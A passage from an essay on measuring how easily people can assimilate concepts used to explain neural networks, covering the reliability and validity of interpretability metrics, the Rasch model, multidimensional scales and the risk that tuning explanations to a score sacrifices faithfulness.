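Assimilability depends on the explainee by definition, and Sokol and Flach list some of the reasons, including people's background knowledge, experience and expectations. How much it depends on the explainee is less clear. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered questions about which parts of an AI system's written reasoning had really depended on which other parts. Nobody got more than half of the questions right, and scientific training, education and experience with AI made no difference. But the test was hard for everyone, which may have hidden differences between readers.

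The second premise rests on a confusion between depending on a person and depending on that person's opinion. If a drug requires 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, a 20 kg child needs 200 mg and a 70 kg adult needs 700 mg. The right dose depends on the patient but not on the patient's opinion, and two pharmacists who weigh the same patient on the same scales will calculate the same dose. Similarly, whether an engineer can pick out microaneurysms in new photographs depends on the engineer, but not on the engineer's confidence.

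Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish actual, or objective, understanding from the subjective understanding that people report. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) includes the same distinction in a formula that defines an explanation's effectiveness as the change in the explainee's understanding, on a scale from −1 to 1. If someone's understanding rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the effectiveness is 0.4, even if they think they learned nothing. If the explanation confuses them, the effectiveness is negative.

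The third premise is also too strong. We can count how many of 100 patients call a concept confusing, even though whether it is confusing may be a matter of opinion. A better version of this objection is available, because assimilability involves a value judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as using a concept correctly and how often a person must do so. If a hospital requires people to find 95% of microaneurysms and a software team requires 70%, an engineer who finds 80% fails the hospital's test and passes the software team's.

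Definitions in the science of well-being also rely on values. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova argues that researchers should develop principles for using claims that rely on values legitimately, rather than try to eliminate them. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that objectivity comes from being open about value judgements and able to justify them publicly. For assimilability, this would mean stating the test's purpose and the reasons for the pass mark, so that a doctor who thinks 70% is too low can object. The engineer's 80% doesn't depend on the pass mark.

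### Reliability and validity

A procedure can give the same number no matter who runs it and still measure the wrong thing. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) presents a score that a program calculates using language models. It also compares the score with how well people answered questions after reading explanations, because the program alone can't show whether a higher score means that people understand more.

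Researchers who study measurement call these two requirements reliability and validity. *SPHERE* (2025) describes an evaluation as reliable if it produces consistent results and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random errors reduce reliability, while systematic errors reduce validity. Asking people whether they know the word "impressive" might be very reliable, because they would say yes every time, but it would not be a valid test of whether they know what an "impressive" X-ray is.

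Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, checked 14 automatic measures for both properties. They took 200 concepts from a small language model, Pythia-70M. Half were single neurons, and half came from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that separates activations into many candidate concepts. Seven of the measures were for faithfulness and tracked how the model's output or error changed when the researchers removed or slightly strengthened a concept. The other seven were for readability, which Li and colleagues define as how well people can understand a concept. Most of these check whether the words associated with a concept are similar in meaning, as with one concept that responded to "north", "west" and "east".

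A score consists of a true value and random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between concepts:

reliability = *σ*²(true) / *σ*²(observed)

If the true values have a variance of 9 and the errors add 1, the reliability is 9/10, or 0.9, the minimum that Li and colleagues accepted. Nobody can observe the true values, so they estimated reliability by calculating each measure twice and correlating the results. They also compared scores from different batches of text using Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the batches agree.

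Four measures failed:

- LLM-Score, in which a language model describes a concept and then uses the description to predict the concept's activations, gave different results when repeated.
- GRAD-Loss, a faithfulness measure based on how a tiny change to the concept affects the model's error, varied too much between batches.
- IN-UCI and IN-UMass, which count how often a concept's words occur together, also varied too much between batches.

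Counting how often words appear together can also miss that they are related. A text that mentions north may never mention west, so IN-UCI, which relies on these counts, ranked the concept for compass directions 172nd out of 200. IN-EmbCos, which compares the words' embeddings, ranked it first.

These checks are easier to pass than they seem. A measure with no random steps always gives the same result on the same data, however bad it is. Alpha also rises with the number of batches. Li and colleagues used ten, and with ten batches of equal variance, alpha reaches 0.9 when the average correlation between two batches is only 0.47.

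To check the measures' validity, Li and colleagues had three people rate the concepts' readability from 1 to 5. They compared the scores using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of concepts in the same order and 0 if they agree on the order as often as they disagree. The raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.77 for the words that activate a concept and 0.75 for the words the concept makes the model more likely to produce. For the activating words, the correlation with the ratings was 0.56 for IN-EmbCos and 0.54 for the rejected LLM-Score, so averaging several runs of LLM-Score might make it useful.

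### Later tests of reliability

A more recent study found larger problems with scores that rely on language models. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four such scores on concepts from sparse autoencoders. In each case, one language model describes a concept and another uses the description for a task:

- simulation: predict how strongly each word activates the concept
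- detection: pick out the texts that activate it
- fuzzing: judge whether someone has marked the right words in a text
- purity: label texts by whether they fit the description, to check that the strongest activations belong to the concept

They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between concepts divided by the total variance. A value of 0.75 or more is good, and a value below 0.5 is poor. The table gives their results for the language model Pythia-160M.

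| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Most scores were reliable when the wording changed, but none was reliable when the example texts changed. The average detection score varied only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, even though the scores of individual concepts moved up and down. Some concepts may really be easier to recognize in one kind of text than another, but reliability was poor even between two similar collections of web pages. An explainer can therefore learn little from a single run about whether a particular concept is understandable. The study used only one model for scoring and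 did not test validity.

Human raters do not always agree about explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected 2,004 ratings of explanations and found low agreement between individuals, although averages were somewhat more reliable. In *From Input to Output* (2026), by contrast, two interpretability researchers agreed on whether an explanation was plausible for 37 of 40 concepts. Li and colleagues' raters also agreed well, but they came from one academic institution and were chosen for their similar education.

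Disagreement between people about a concept's assimilability isn't necessarily an error. A doctor may accurately report that "microaneurysm" is easy to understand, while an engineer accurately reports that it is baffling. Recruiting similar raters increases agreement by removing the differences that a measure of assimilability should detect. A better check would be whether the same person gets similar results on two equivalent tests.

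Ratings can also be consistent without showing which quality people are rating. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) used questionnaires about six aspects of explanations, including trust, satisfaction and cognitive load. The answers within each aspect were consistent, but the aspects overlapped so much that the analysis could not properly separate them. A questionnaire on assimilability might instead measure whether people liked the explanation.

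### The Rasch model

Test results depend on both the person and the questions. A reader might get 80% right because they know a lot or because the concepts were easy. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, separates the two, so it is a candidate for measuring assimilability. It gives each person an ability *b* and each concept a difficulty *d*, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

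*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* − *d*))

Equivalently, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b* − *d*. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Suppose one reader has an ability of 1 and another an ability of −1.

| Difficulty of the concept | Reader with ability 1 | Reader with ability −1 | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
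| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2 |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 22 | 2 |

The gap between the readers in percentage points is about half as large for the harder concept. The gap in log-odds is 2 for both concepts, because *d* cancels when we subtract one reader's log-odds from the other's.

We can also compare the concepts without knowing anyone's ability. If a reader gets exactly one of these two concepts right, the chance that it is the easier one is 1 / (1 + *e*^−2), or 88%, for both readers. The stronger reader is more likely to get both right and the weaker reader to get both wrong, but this comparison leaves out those cases. Researchers could therefore estimate how much harder one concept is than another even if their volunteers were unusually able.

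The Danish statistician Georg Rasch called this property "specific objectivity". In *On Specific Objectivity*, he explains that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they answer or who else takes the test. He illustrates the problem with two ashtrays. Neither breaks when dropped from a low height, and both break when dropped from a great height. Only a fall from a middle height shows that one is sturdier. Recording only who passes a test has the same weakness, because a very easy concept makes every reader look equally able.

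Rasch called this objectivity "specific" because it holds only within a frame of reference, meaning a particular set of people, questions and possible answers. Stenner, in *Objectivity*, contrasts this with temperature, which has the same value in Celsius whichever thermometer we use. Stenner attributes the difference to how advanced the theory behind the instrument is, not to any basic divide between the social and physical sciences. A comparable theory of assimilability would have to predict how hard a concept is before anyone tested it on people.

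*b* is estimated from a person's answers, whereas the parameter *p* in EiX-GNN is set by hand. The estimate is meaningful only if the model fits those answers. One check is to estimate people's abilities once from the easy concepts and once from the hard ones, and see whether the results agree. Guessing can make the fit worse. The model gives the weaker reader a 5% chance of answering correctly on the harder concept, but if the question has two options, they would be right half the time by guessing.

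*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) used a one-parameter model of this kind to score people who had received explanations. Participants learned about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations, and the other chose questions to ask a chatbot. To test simulatability, both groups then predicted the income model's output for people they had seen before the explanations. The scores covered 107 participants and allowed for some predictions being harder than others.

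The chatbot group understood the model significantly better, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood it or how confident they were. This supports the distinction between objective and subjective understanding. However, the study's difficulty scores are for individual predictions, not concepts, so the results don't show whether "occupation" is harder to assimilate than "investment outcome". *Explanation-by-Example Based on Item Response Theory* (2022) uses item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, to explain a machine-learning model's performance rather than to score the people who receive explanations.

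### When one scale is not enough

Before their main study, Mindlin and colleagues tried their experiment on 80 computer science students with a model that predicted diabetes. The students had difficulty with the medical names of its features, and some searched for them online or guessed. The researchers switched to predicting income, a more familiar subject. This made the two types of explanation easier to compare, but it removed the kind of difficulty that a measure of assimilability needs to capture.

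Doctors would presumably have found the medical terms easier and technical terms harder. Suppose a doctor and an engineer have the following chances of using two concepts correctly.

| Concept | Doctor | Engineer | Doctor's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysm | 95% | 27% | 3.9 |
| Gradient | 27% | 95% | −3.9 |

In the Rasch model, the doctor's lead has to be the same for every concept, so no choice of abilities and difficulties can produce this table. If we fitted the model anyway, it would give the two people equal abilities and the two concepts equal difficulties, so it would predict a 61% chance in all four cases and be wrong in each. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because the error is systematic.

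One solution is to use several scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes multidimensional versions of these models, with two or more kinds of ability and difficulty. The doctor might have an ability of 3 for medical concepts and −1 for machine-learning concepts, and the engineer the reverse. If each concept has a difficulty of 0 on its own scale, these values reproduce the table.

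We then can't say which person has more ability overall without deciding how much each scale matters. Suppose an explanation requires both concepts, and success on one is independent of success on the other. Each person has a 0.95 × 0.27 = 26% chance of using both correctly, but the doctor needs help with "gradient" and the engineer with "microaneurysm".

It is also unclear how many scales are needed. Eye specialists and heart specialists may find different medical concepts hard, and coping with detail may need its own scale. Researchers could test a proposed scale by estimating the concepts' difficulties separately for two groups. If the differences in difficulty between concepts were about the same in both groups, the groups could share the scale. Giving every concept its own scale would fit any set of answers but couldn't predict how someone would do on a new concept.

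### People who learn and averages that fit nobody

A person's score can change as they learn, but this doesn't make the score less objective, any more than a child's growth makes height subjective. Rasch developed his approach because of a similar problem. In 1951, the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 former pupils who had received extra teaching. As the pupils improved, their teachers had given them harder texts, so nobody could compare their error counts directly. Rasch tested about 500 other pupils on two or three of the texts each to measure the texts' relative difficulty.

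The same method could track an engineer who is learning about a neural network. Suppose they get 27% of questions right on concepts of difficulty 0, and a month later get 27% right on concepts of difficulty 2. Their ability has risen from −1 to 1. This works only if teaching raises their log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every concept. If the engineer takes a lesson on microaneurysms alone, that concept becomes easier for them relative to the others, and a single ability score can't describe the change.

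Averaging can also hide differences between people. If half of a group understands a concept 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the average is 50%, which describes nobody in the group. A researcher can report the two halves separately if they know how to divide the group. For a decision about one patient, testing that patient would be better.

This requires more questions per person. In the Rasch model, if the difficulty of every question roughly matches the person's ability, the standard error of the estimated ability is about 2/√*n* for *n* questions. With 16 questions it is 0.5, so someone with an estimated ability of 0 could plausibly have a true ability anywhere between −1 and 1. Their chance of success on a concept of difficulty 0 would then be between 27% and 73%. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take 100 questions, which may be reasonable for a doctor who will use the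 network every day but not for a patient who needs one explanation.

### Optimising for the score

Developers can adjust their explanation methods to raise an assimilability score. This could help people if the methods choose clearer concepts that still describe the network. But a method could also raise the score by replacing an unfamiliar concept that the network uses with a familiar one the network doesn't use.

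Suppose the retina network relies partly on a texture that doctors have no name for. An explanation method can mention microaneurysms, which doctors know well, or try to describe the texture. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Assimilability | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Texture | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A method that maximizes assimilability will choose the microaneurysm explanation. So will one that maximizes the average of assimilability and faithfulness, because a high score for the first makes up for a low score for the second. The doctor would then fully understand the explanation but have a wrong idea of how the network works. A safer method would reject any explanation with a faithfulness below, say, 0.5 and choose the most assimilable of the rest.

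Among the measures that Li and colleagues kept, those of readability and faithfulness had correlations of only 0.0 to 0.3, which suggests that choosing the most readable concepts would do little to select faithful ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* found that people who took longer over their answers were no more accurate, so readers may not notice a misleading explanation just by thinking about it for longer. That study tested how people interpret reasoning texts, not explanations tuned to an assimilability score, so it doesn't show how much harm such tuning would do.

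Simulatability tests would expose some false explanations, but they might miss one that mentions bare trees when the network responds to snow. Developers could also tune a method to the weaknesses of a particular faithfulness measure, or to a stand-in language model that responds to words like Gemma's "lack". A final evaluation should therefore use faithfulness measures, questions and human readers that were not used in the tuning.
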